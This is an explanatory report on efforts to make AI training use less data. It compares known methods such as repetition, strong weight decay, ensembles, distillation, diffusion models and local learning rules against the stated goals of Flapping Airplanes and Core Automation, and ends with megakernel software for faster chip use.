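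Paying experts makes sense for skills that thousands of customers need, but less sense for one insurance company's procedures, which perhaps three employees fully understand. The company may also refuse to share its records, because its competitors could benefit from a model trained on them. Forethought notes that AI developers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects businesses to become less resistant as AI becomes more valuable, partly because a developer could train a separate model for each company that only that company could use.

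Forethought also calculates how quickly developers could collect data if everyone cooperated. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. A job that only one person does would produce just four months. A model that could learn from that one person would need about a thousandth of the data the larger group would provide. A big gain in data efficiency would be most valuable for jobs that few people do, and neither a larger crawl of the web nor a better rewriter would be much of a substitute.

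Forethought thinks a learning method that works on text would also work in a factory, because learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A model trained to play chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games, and the transformer was first used for text before researchers applied it to images, sound and robot control. This is encouraging for both startups, since they could develop a method where experiments are cheap and use it where data is scarce. However, AlphaZero could play millions of practice games because chess and Go are easy to simulate, and a method that transfers to a factory could still need more practice than the factory can offer.

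### From a data shortage to a supply shortage

Flapping Airplanes now makes a broader argument than the one Cahn made for it. According to Stanciuc, Asher Spector argued in October 2026 that the world will want more AI than the available chips and data can support. This could be true even if the internet has not run out of text, because supplies of both chips and data can grow every year and still fall behind demand. A company that gets more from each chip could do well even if text stayed plentiful.

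Spector's claim that demand for chips is outrunning supply is easier to check. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of the growth in spending may come from higher prices, or from these two companies taking a larger share of the chips, but it fits Spector's claim.

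The industry is also getting better at using the chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported nearly 80% more agent work. The 10% improvement per chip that Spector described as so valuable is small by comparison, but it could still be worth a lot of money. Anthropic alone was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a tenth of that is almost $4 billion.

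## How much data known methods already save

Developers already know several ways to get more out of a fixed amount of text, and a new learning method has to beat these as well as standard training. Developers use them sparingly in most large models because, for years, text was plentiful and compute was scarce. In small experiments, the best combinations now reduce the data needed by a factor of about four to thirteen, depending mainly on what they are compared with.

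### What a larger model can save

The simplest way to save data is to train a larger model. Under the scaling law, the most data this can save depends on how the developer initially splits compute between parameters and tokens. The usual starting point is the compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

Training compute grows with N times D, so a developer who adds 1% to the parameters has to give up about 1% of the tokens. At the compute-optimal point this swap leaves the loss unchanged. The extra parameters shrink the size term by about a%, the missing tokens raise the data term by about b%, and these two changes cancel:

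a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so the developer can cut the data until the data term has grown to 1 + b/a times its old value. The data term rises only with the power b of the cut, which gives:

maximum saving = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (DeepMind, 2022) gives a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which make the maximum about 8.5. The earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model with 1.4 trillion tokens, gave only a little over four. DeepMind's constants imply that a model should have about 70 tokens per parameter. That model had 20, so by those constants it was too large for its data.

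In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues traced this inconsistency to rounded constants and to fitting software that stopped too early. They recovered DeepMind's results from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting a = 0.348, b = 0.366 and an ideal ratio of about 20. With these values, the maximum saving becomes 7.1. The constants in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also give 7.1, but both fits reuse DeepMind's results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained new models and got quite different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, which happen to give 8.5 again.

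Getting near the ceiling takes a much larger model and much more compute. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the data takes 2.5 times as many parameters and about 1.3 times the compute. Training on a fifth of the data takes 62 times the parameters and 12 times the compute, and training on a seventh takes more than 200,000 times the parameters.

A developer who starts with a smaller model can save more data. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was trained on ten times the ideal amount of text, the same formula gives a maximum saving of about 29-fold. Some of the text used to train current models therefore substitutes for parameters, and a developer could do without it by accepting a larger model that costs more to run.

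All these ceilings are probably too high, because the formula is least reliable for very large models with very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded from their main fit the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared the formula with hundreds of training runs and found the largest errors where size and data were most out of balance. It fixed most of the problem by raising the sum of the two terms to a power, so that size and data interact. The expression for the maximum saving still holds after this change, but a and b have to be estimated again.

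*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar interaction. According to the original formula, having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million should raise every model's loss by the same amount. In the experiments, it raised the loss of larger models more, so extra parameters make up for missing text less well than the formula predicts.

### Reading the same text again

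The formula also leaves out rereading. One training step barely raises the probability of "noon" in the ferry sentence, so the model can still learn a lot from a second pass. But with each further pass, it also learns that particular sentence. Eventually it predicts "noon" because it has memorised the sentence, and its predictions about other text get worse. Researchers call this overfitting and detect it with the validation loss, which is the loss on text they kept out of training.

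*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more closely by training models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for between one and 16 passes, and comparing them with models trained once on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after roughly this many passes:

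R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The formula gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. If a developer stops at five passes, the first counts in full and the other four count half, so the text trains the model as well as three times as much fresh text would. Training on that much fresh text would have taken three passes' worth of compute instead of five. Repetition therefore cuts the text needed to a third and uses about 1.7 times the compute, one of the smallest increases among ways to save data.

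The benefit of repeating data also runs out quickly. For a fixed dataset, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Further passes raised the validation loss. Models also did much worse when they trained on each part of the text several times in a row before moving on to the next.

Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic about large models. They estimate that a model with 3 billion parameters, trained at the ideal ratio of text to parameters, should make about four passes over its text, and that larger models should make fewer. They also predict that rewriting the text, the method that Roberts and colleagues tested, stops helping at 7 billion parameters. These are long extrapolations from models with at most 600 million parameters, and a small model rewrote the text.

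The two studies' results also conflict for models trained on more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong find that repeated text keeps more of its value in these models, whereas Qin and colleagues find that it loses value faster. Chai and Xiong's result is more convincing because they compared each run directly with fresh-data runs. Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted formula, which can turn a tiny error in the loss into a large error in the value of a token.

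### Stopping a large model from memorising

A developer can postpone overfitting by making it harder for the model to store details that it rarely uses. Regularization is the general name for such methods, and the most common is weight decay, which adds a term to the gradient descent rule:

new θ = θ − η × (slope of the loss + λθ)

The new term pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, and λ sets the strength of the pull. A pattern that appears throughout the text keeps pushing the relevant parameters back away from zero. A detail from one sentence does this only when training returns to that sentence, so it tends to fade in between.

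In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how far this and other methods could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They first tuned an ordinary recipe, trying different model sizes and numbers of passes over the text. Results stopped improving at 600 million parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse. For their largest models, the best λ was about 30 times the usual value of 0.1, and with that setting the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

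The 1.4-billion-parameter model then reached a loss that the ordinary recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model would raise this figure only to 2.29. The ordinary recipe already repeats its text and uses the best model size for that text, so these gains are in addition to what repetition saves.

Other researchers find similar benefits. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%. Xu and colleagues added a second kind of regularization by also training the model on copies of the text with some tokens hidden, so that it cannot rely on the exact wording. They borrowed the idea from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens. Adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but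 the model has to process everything twice.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions the developer averages. Suppose two models give "noon" probabilities of 10% and 60%. Their losses are 2.30 and 0.51, or 1.41 on average. The average probability is 35%, and its loss is only 1.05. This is a general property of the logarithm: the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the members, and the gap is larger when the members disagree more. (Kim and colleagues average the scores from which each model computes its probabilities, which works in a similar way.)

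The models in each ensemble have the same design and training text, and differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text. That is enough for them to make different mistakes, possibly because each model learns to rely on only one of several clues that would predict the next word.

Kim and colleagues found that three models of 300 million parameters, averaged together, beat their estimate for a single infinitely large model. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters matched what the ordinary recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The study's headline figure, 5.17 times less data, is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The 3.75 figure is a better guide to what is possible in practice because the researchers trained that ensemble.

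The advantage held up in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The exponent b, which describes how quickly the loss falls with more data, was nearly the same for every recipe, between 0.23 and 0.24. Ensembles therefore seem to lower B without changing b. If that is right, a developer could expect the saving to stay roughly fivefold with trillions of tokens, rather than grow to a hundredfold. Kim and colleagues warn that these fits are noisy, and each rests on only four dataset sizes.

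Flapping Airplanes probably knows this baseline well, since Kim and colleagues thank Ben Spector for discussions or comments on a draft.

### Teaching one model what the ensemble knows

Running eight models for every prediction takes eight times as much compute as running one. Distillation reduces this by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original text. The best single model of that size had a validation loss of 3.57, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.36 for the student. The student therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size.

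The teacher's text probably helps for the same reason rewritten documents do. A teacher that has learned "noon" and "midday" are interchangeable will sometimes write one and sometimes the other. The student can also learn directly from the teacher's probabilities, which immediately show that "midday" is a much better guess than an unrelated word.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Kim and colleagues also trained a student on text generated by a single model of the same size, and the student clearly outperformed that model. Mixing the original text into the student's training data appears to be important for avoiding model collapse.

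### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The AI laboratory Q Labs has turned this kind of research into an open competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Contestants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. The main track has almost no limit on compute, although Q Labs initially set a practical maximum of 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. The name plays on "speedruns", in which contestants try to reach a given loss as fast as possible. Q Labs argues that speedruns rule out slow methods that would learn more from the same text.

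The first entry, in February 2026, had a loss of 3.402. By March, an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models from Q Labs, with 18 billion parameters in all, used a tenth of the data to match a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The April record of 3.001 took 68 hours on 32 H100s.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, lowered the loss to 2.987 in June, the best published result found. To avoid the waste of training every ensemble member from scratch, they saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the text and used the copies as members. They raised the step size at the start of each two-pass cycle to push the model away from its current solution, then lowered it so that the next copy could settle somewhere slightly different. Each copy also learned from the previous copy's predicted probabilities. They used a small amount of separate text to set each copy's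 weight in the average. The largest version made a total of 960 passes across five training runs.

Q Labs calculates how much data it saves by comparing its losses with a reference curve from nanochat, a simple open-source training recipe. Nanochat would need about 1.29 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.987, which is 12.9 times as many as Q Labs used. Measured by the average score on three easy benchmarks, the saving is 16-fold.

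This reference makes the saving look larger than it would against a stronger baseline. Nanochat has a loss of 4.73 after training on 100 million tokens. Mandal and colleagues report that their model, trained normally, reaches 3.80 after one pass and 3.37 after four. On the reference curve, those losses already count as 2.3-fold and fourfold savings. The hundreds of further passes, the ensemble and the distillation therefore multiply the saving by only about three. This is close to the 3.75-fold saving that Kim and colleagues measured against a baseline that repeats its text.

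The contest is also very small. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 200,000 times as much text, and Q Labs says it is an open question whether the winning techniques work at larger scales. Kim and colleagues tested with up to 1.6 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the Slowrun, but that is still less than a ten-thousandth of 20 trillion.

### Learning from a child's supply of words

The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text, which is closer to human experience. Much of the text is speech or writing for children. The organisers score models on grammar, comprehension and other language tasks, not just validation loss. In the first year, the winning entries scored higher on these tasks than models trained on trillions of words. That result shows that a model can learn a lot of grammar from a small amount of text, but the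 tasks require little of the broad knowledge that larger models also pick up.

The model that won in 2024 learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The organisers found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher, so some of the apparent progress in data efficiency came from using more compute. In 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text, which would rule out a Slowrun entry with 960 passes.

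### Better text or better models

Many developers have improved pretraining by choosing better text rather than by getting models to learn more from each word. In 2026, researchers measured the two effects separately. They took a typical public model recipe and a typical public dataset from each stage of the field between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest came from OLMo 2, an open model.

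Switching from the oldest dataset to the newest cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest. The reduction factor from better data was 3.24 times the factor from better models.

This may be less discouraging than it looks for two companies that want to improve models and learning algorithms, because the experiment measured savings in compute, and a recipe can save compute without saving any data. The runs were also tiny, with at most 10¹⁹ operations, and many changes to models since 2019 were meant to keep much larger runs stable. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, since they have little capacity to spare for poor data. The benchmarks mostly use ordinary English prose, which favours well-filtered web pages, and the researchers did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning. The ratio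 of 3.24 could be quite different for a leading model.

Slow progress in the past doesn't mean that data efficiency is hard to improve, because until recently researchers mostly judged a recipe by how well it used compute when text was plentiful. When Q Labs asked people to ignore compute, the data saving on its reference curve rose from 3.9-fold to 12.9-fold in about four months. Some of that gain came from combining old ideas, which nobody had much reason to do before, so the pace may not last.

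### What is left for a hundredfold gain

All these methods use extra compute to save data, but some need far more than others for the same saving. The table compares the compute each method uses with the compute needed to reach the same loss by training the baseline on more fresh text. The figures are rough calculations from published model sizes and numbers of passes, and they assume that the baseline model stays the same size.

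| Method | Data saving | Training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone, by the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues | 5 times | 12 times | 62 times |
| Five passes, from Chai and Xiong | 3 times | 1.7 times | unchanged |
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay, from Kim and colleagues | 2.1 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Five such models averaged, from Kim and colleagues | 3.75 times | 12 times | 12 times |
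| Largest Slowrun entry, from Mandal and colleagues | 12.9 times | 170 times | 37 times with 16 copies |

The Slowrun entry uses so much compute partly because of its repeated passes over the data and partly because it runs ten of the model's 30 layers five times for every token. Distillation could reduce the compute needed to run an ensemble to that of a single model, although producing the teacher's text and training the student take extra compute. Sparse models, in which many connections are switched off, could reduce the compute needed for training. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), they matched ordinary models on repeated text with an eighth to a tenth of the training compute.

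The savings in the table cannot simply be multiplied, because the later rows already include repetition and larger models. Rewriting overlaps less with the other methods. Even so, combining Yu and Xiong's best gain of 5.2 times with the Slowrun's 12.9 would almost certainly save less than the full product of 67 times, since both methods make repeated exposure to the same text more useful.

Core Automation's goal of using 100 times less data is therefore well beyond known methods. How far beyond depends on the baseline, which press coverage of the goal does not give. If the baseline is nanochat trained on 100 million tokens, the company would need to improve eightfold on the Slowrun's result. If it is a well-tuned model that already trains on its text more than once, the company would need to improve about 27-fold on the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained. A tenfold gain over a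 simple baseline at this scale would only match what Q Labs published in March.

Flapping Airplanes has promised to use fewer chips as well as less data. Of the methods in the table, only repetition comes close to doing both, and it stops working after a handful of passes over the data.

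## Flapping Airplanes and the search for a different learning rule

Flapping Airplanes has said very little about how it would improve on these methods. It wants to take ideas from biology, expects to need new loss functions and may drop gradient descent. In January 2026, TBPN Digest reported that the founders planned to build in public and release research "soon". As of early December, the company appears not to have released any paper, code or benchmark result on data efficiency. The only technical work it is known to have demonstrated is software that runs models faster.

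A year without results is not very surprising for a laboratory like this. Cahn argues for research projects that may take five to ten years, and for making many bets that each have a low chance of working. Under that plan, most of the company's ideas will probably fail, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the laboratory is close to a breakthrough.

The hiring follows the same reasoning. GV says the recruits include high-school prodigies and mathematics olympians, chosen partly because they have not yet learned to believe in scale. Index Ventures says the company pairs young people with established researchers. Cahn defends hiring young people by pointing out that Einstein was 26 in his best year, but that is only one example. More persuasively, he worries that the large laboratories draw so many doctoral students into scaling work that few people are left to try unpopular ideas.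 He says Flapping Airplanes offers the independence of a doctorate while narrowing the gap in pay.

Inexperience carries a particular risk in this field because a badly tuned baseline is easy to beat. For example, Kim and colleagues needed unusually strong weight decay. A researcher who missed this could mistake almost any method that discourages memorising for a new principle of learning.

Other researchers have published extensively on new objectives and replacements for gradient descent. Their work shows what such changes involve, but there is no evidence that Flapping Airplanes is using any of these methods.

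### One step of gradient descent

Consider a network with just two parameters. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get a hidden value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y:

h = w₁ × x
y = w₂ × h

If x is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, then h is 2 and the output is 6. If the right answer is 10, the output is 4 too low. To keep the arithmetic simple, we define the loss as half the square of that error, so the loss is 8.

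A small increase in w₂ raises the output by twice as much, because h is 2. The slope of the loss for w₂ is therefore −(4 × 2) = −8. The effect of w₁ passes through w₂, which triples it, so the slope for w₁ is −(4 × 3 × 1) = −12. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent changes w₁ to 2.12 and w₂ to 3.08. The output rises to 6.53 and the loss falls to about 6.0.

The slope for w₁ depends on the error at the output and on the value of w₂. In a network with a hundred layers, the slope for a parameter in the first layer depends on all the layers after it. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these slopes. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, multiplying by the parameters it passes. One backward pass gives the slope for every parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produced the prediction. The alternative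 of changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the model would take billions of runs for a single step.

Backpropagation calculates the slopes and gradient descent uses them, so a lab could replace either one. It isn't clear that either is the reason models need so much text. The slopes are exact, but they only describe the effect of a very small change to the parameters on the current batch of text. They don't show how far a parameter can move before the model gets worse at something else. A learning rule that supplied this information might learn more from each example.

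### Filling in blanks

The least drastic option keeps gradient descent and changes what the model predicts. Diffusion language models are one example, and Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea of hiding tokens from them. Training usually hides a random share of the tokens in a text, from a few to nearly all, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side. To write, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

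"The ferry leaves at noon." has six tokens. On every pass, an ordinary language model makes the same six predictions, each from the tokens to the left. A diffusion model might have to predict "noon" from the whole of the rest of the sentence, or from "ferry" alone. Any of the six tokens can be the target, and each of the other five can be visible or hidden:

6 × 2⁵ = 192 different predictions

Memorising one sequence of words helps a model less when it is trained on new versions of the exercise, so repeated text should stay useful for longer.

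Two groups tested this in 2025. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained diffusion models and ordinary models on the same small datasets of 25 million to 100 million tokens. For diffusion models, repeated text stayed nearly as good as fresh text for about 100 passes, compared with the usual four or so for ordinary models. The ordinary models did better early in training, but the diffusion models overtook them after many more passes. The comparison was slightly unfair to diffusion, because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss.

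Ni, Liu and colleagues found the same crossover on a larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. In their largest comparison, models with 1.7 billion parameters each read 10 billion tokens of Python code about 150 times, and the diffusion model ended up ahead. They estimate that diffusion can eventually get more than three times as much out of the same text.

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same loss when text was plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues also fitted a rule for the amount of compute at which diffusion overtakes ordinary training. With ten times as much text, that amount grows about 150-fold, while the ideal compute budget for an ordinary model grows only about 100-fold. If the rule held from 100 million tokens to a trillion, the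 compute needed for diffusion to overtake would grow about five times as much as the ideal budget. An extrapolation that long deserves little weight, but it gives no reason to expect diffusion's advantage to grow.

Researchers also disagree about where the saving comes from. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute most of it to randomly hiding input tokens. They got similar gains in ordinary models from weight decay and from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but did not close the gap. Xu and colleagues' result fits Gao's view better, because hiding tokens gave them only a small gain on top of strong weight decay. Diffusion does save data, but probably much less than threefold against a baseline tuned as carefully as Kim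 and colleagues'.

### Local learning rules

A more radical project is to replace backpropagation. Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain uses it, because a connection between two brain cells carries signals in one direction and has no obvious way to receive an error that depends on the exact strength of connections further along. A local learning rule avoids this problem by changing each parameter using only information available at the two ends of its connection.

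Predictive coding is one of the best-studied rules of this kind. It grew out of a 1999 model of the visual system by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard, in which each level predicts the activity of a neighbouring level and passes on only the errors. To train a network this way, software fixes the output at the right answer, then adjusts the hidden values before changing any parameters.

In the two-parameter network, the output is now fixed at 10 and h is free to change from its starting value of 2. The first error, h − w₁x, is the difference between h and the value predicted from the input. The second, 10 − w₂h, is the difference between the right answer and the value predicted from h. Raising h from 2 increases the first error and reduces the second, and the sum of their squares is smallest when h is 3.2. The errors are then 1.2 at the hidden value and 0.4 at the output.

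Only now do the parameters change, each by the step size times the error at one end and the activity at the other:

change in w₁ = η × 1.2 × 1
change in w₂ = η × 0.4 × 3.2

Neither formula contains the other parameter. The error still travelled backwards through w₂ (1.2 is 3 times 0.4), but it did so across a single connection while h was settling. In a deep network, the hidden values in every layer have to adjust to one another many times before the error reaches the first layer.

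James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that predictive coding can make nearly the same parameter changes as backpropagation. This helped neuroscientists looking for a way the brain might do something similar. But a rule that makes the same changes will learn the same things from the same examples, so predictive coding can only save data in cases where its changes differ from backpropagation's.

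Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. A bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, and it can't hear the water but still smells the salmon. Backpropagation corrects the mistake about sound partly by weakening connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less salmon next time. In predictive coding, the hidden activity settles before the connections change, and the connections to smell then grow stronger to compensate, so the bear still expects to smell salmon.

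Developers also keep gradient steps small because of this interference, so a rule that reduced it could learn more from each example. In Song and colleagues' simulations, predictive coding learned better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when there were few examples, and when tasks alternated. But the networks were small and most of the tasks were simple, such as sorting tiny pictures of clothes.

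Predictive coding has had trouble with deeper networks. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), Pinchetti and colleagues found that it matched backpropagation on image classifiers with five to seven layers. In deeper networks, backpropagation improved but predictive coding got worse, because too little of the error reached the early layers. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley fixed much of this by changing how the network scales its signals. They trained networks of more than 100 layers, but tested them on simple image tasks.

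Other local rules have had similar trouble. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a small network can learn even if its errors travel back through fixed random connections. Two years later, Bartunov and colleagues tested this and related methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The methods did far worse than backpropagation.

Predictive coding may save data in small networks, but on ordinary chips it takes more compute than backpropagation because the hidden values need many rounds of adjustment for each step. It could work better on chips that keep memory and calculation together. Evidence that it saves data in language models would be much more interesting than another demonstration that it can match backpropagation.

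### Keeping the random changes that work

Evolution strategies train a model without a backward sweep. They add small random changes to all the parameters at once, run the altered model and record its score. After many trials, they move the parameters towards the changes that scored well.

Suppose a trial on the two-parameter network raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by 0.1 each. The output is 2.1 × 2.9 = 6.09 and the loss is 7.64. The opposite changes give an output of 5.89 and a loss of 8.45. With the earlier step size of 0.01, an update based on the difference between these losses raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by 0.04 each. The network improves slightly, even though w₂ has moved the wrong way.

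Another pair of trials, one raising both parameters and one lowering both, shows a larger difference in score, so both parameters move up by 0.2. The two moves average 0.12 for w₁ and 0.08 for w₂, the same as the gradient step. Two pairs of trials were enough because there are two parameters. A full estimate for a billion parameters would take about a billion pairs, because each trial produces only one score. A backward sweep produces a slope for every parameter.

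In practice a rough estimate can be enough. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI (2017) taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes by running trials on 1,440 processor cores. The method suits large numbers of machines because they exchange little more than scores. On Atari games, however, it needed three to ten times as much play as a standard reinforcement learning method to reach the same results. Skipping backpropagation cut the computation for a given amount of play to about a third, which partly made up for the extra play, but the method is still a poor choice when data is scarce.

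The method has since worked on language models already trained by other means. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used it to adjust every parameter in models with billions of parameters. They used only 30 altered copies per step and beat standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. It is surprising that so few copies were enough. A likely explanation is that a pretrained model needs only a slight change to get better at a puzzle, and many different changes will work.

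Pretraining a model from random parameters is much harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient way to produce and run the altered copies. They used it to train a very small language model from scratch, with populations of hundreds of thousands of copies. The method is an engineering advance and allows training with calculations that have no slope, but it doesn't reduce the amount of text a model needs.

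Evolution strategies could still help find a learning rule that does. In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google used them to train a small network that outputs the parameter changes for another model. The network calculates these changes using the slopes from backpropagation, replacing the fixed formula of gradient descent. Training it took about 4,000 chip-months on Google's AI chips, because each trial involved training another model. The learned rule often beat well-tuned standard ones on small models, but it did worse on models with more than about 500 million parameters.

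Metz and colleagues wanted faster training, but a similar search could score each learning rule by how well a model predicts new text after reading very little. This would be closer to what evolution did, with a training run in place of each animal's life. Data-efficient learners would at least need only short runs, so the search would take less compute than one that used trillions of tokens per trial.

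### The argument from the brain

Gu points out that human learning proves a more efficient method exists. This is the best argument for what Flapping Airplanes is attempting, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how the brain works. It is much less useful for finding the method, because whatever rule the brain uses has to run on brain cells, and a rule that works well there could work very badly on a chip.

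A connection in the brain both stores its strength and applies it to passing signals. A chip keeps a model's parameters in memory and has to move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Training avoids most of this movement by processing text in large batches, so the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it on thousands of tokens. A model that learned from a single stream of experience as it arrived, as people do, would have to fetch all its parameters again for every token.

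Ben Spector's own research gives an idea of the cost. In 2025, before the company existed, he worked on running a small version of the Llama model on a single text at a time, as Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, describe. The model's 1.24 billion parameters take up 2.48 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 can read 3.35 terabytes from memory each second:

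3.35 terabytes per second ÷ 2.48 gigabytes ≈ 1,350 tokens per second

Each token requires about two operations per parameter, so at this speed the chip does about 3.3 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the H100 at nearly 1,000 trillion. Even with perfect software, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

A learner that needs little data can be slow, so this objection to copying the brain isn't decisive. On the newer B200 chip, Spector and colleagues got the time per token below 680 microseconds. At that rate, the model could process a person's 200 million tokens in about a day and a half, while 20 trillion tokens would take around 430 years. Training on the text would take several times longer than processing it, and a capable model would be far larger than this one. Even so, a method that needs 100,000 times less text could use 100,000 times as much compute per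 token and cost no more to train.

Users pay for every token when they run a model, however little text it learned from. If Aidan Smith is right that data-efficient models may be no cheaper to run, that is a real commercial problem. It would matter least in fields such as robotics and science, where customers might pay a lot for a model that can learn from the little data they have.

### Software for Nvidia's chips

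The company's in-house replacement for the software that runs Nvidia's chips does not depend on a new theory of learning. According to Stanciuc, Asher Spector said in October 2026 that the company eventually plans to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for others. Spector considers a 10% gain per chip very valuable, though it is modest compared with the gains from his brother's earlier work.

A chip runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which does one or a few operations. Llama-1B needs about a hundred of them to produce one token. Normally a kernel cannot start until the previous one has completely finished, which wastes time at every boundary. If a kernel divides its work into 512 equal pieces on a B200, which has 148 processors, the processors complete three full rounds, and then 80 of them are idle while the other 68 finish the last pieces. Each kernel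 also takes time to start up and to receive its first parameters from memory.

Spector and colleagues estimate how much these pauses add up to on an H100. Llama-1B has 16 layers with seven kernels each, and they assume an optimistic five microseconds of delay per kernel:

16 × 7 × 5 = 560 microseconds

Reading the parameters takes about 740 microseconds, so the total is 1,300. The chip can then produce about 770 tokens a second instead of 1,350, and it spends 43% of the time waiting.

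Their solution was to merge the whole forward pass into a single program, a megakernel. Software prepares a list of instructions for each processor in advance, and a small interpreter on the chip works through it. Hazy Research (2025), Chris Ré's group at Stanford, had already used a simpler version of this approach. As soon as part of a processor's fast memory is free, the interpreter starts loading the parameters for the next instruction, even if the previous one is still finishing. Each completed instruction adds one to a counter, and the instructions that depend on it wait until the counter reaches a set number, so none starts before its inputs are ready.

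The megakernel used 78% of the H100's memory bandwidth, compared with at most 50% for two popular systems, vLLM and SGLang. It ran the model over 1.5 times faster than SGLang and almost 2.5 times faster than vLLM. But the researchers had picked a case where pauses between kernels matter most, a tiny model serving one user. A business with many users processes their requests together, so each kernel has more work to do and the pauses take up a smaller share of the time. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) presents a megakernel for that situation, running a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. It processed 65,536 prompts with over 22% more throughput than SGLang. The group warned that it was fragile research code, but the result makes a 10% gain look quite achievable.

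Large models also run on many chips at once, and those chips have to exchange data. Ben Spector contributed to *ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a set of tools for writing kernels that span several chips.

These megakernels handled only the forward pass, which is enough to run a model but not to train one. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) reports that by October the company had demonstrated a megakernel framework that efficiently ran both forward and backward passes while also playing the video game Doom. Barber thinks the demonstration helped the company raise its latest billion dollars. The company may abandon gradient descent, but its support for the backward pass suggests that either its own experiments still rely on backpropagation or it expects its customers to.

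The software speeds up training but does not by itself reduce the amount of data needed. A megakernel does the same calculations as the separate kernels it replaces, with the same parameters and, apart from rounding, the same results.

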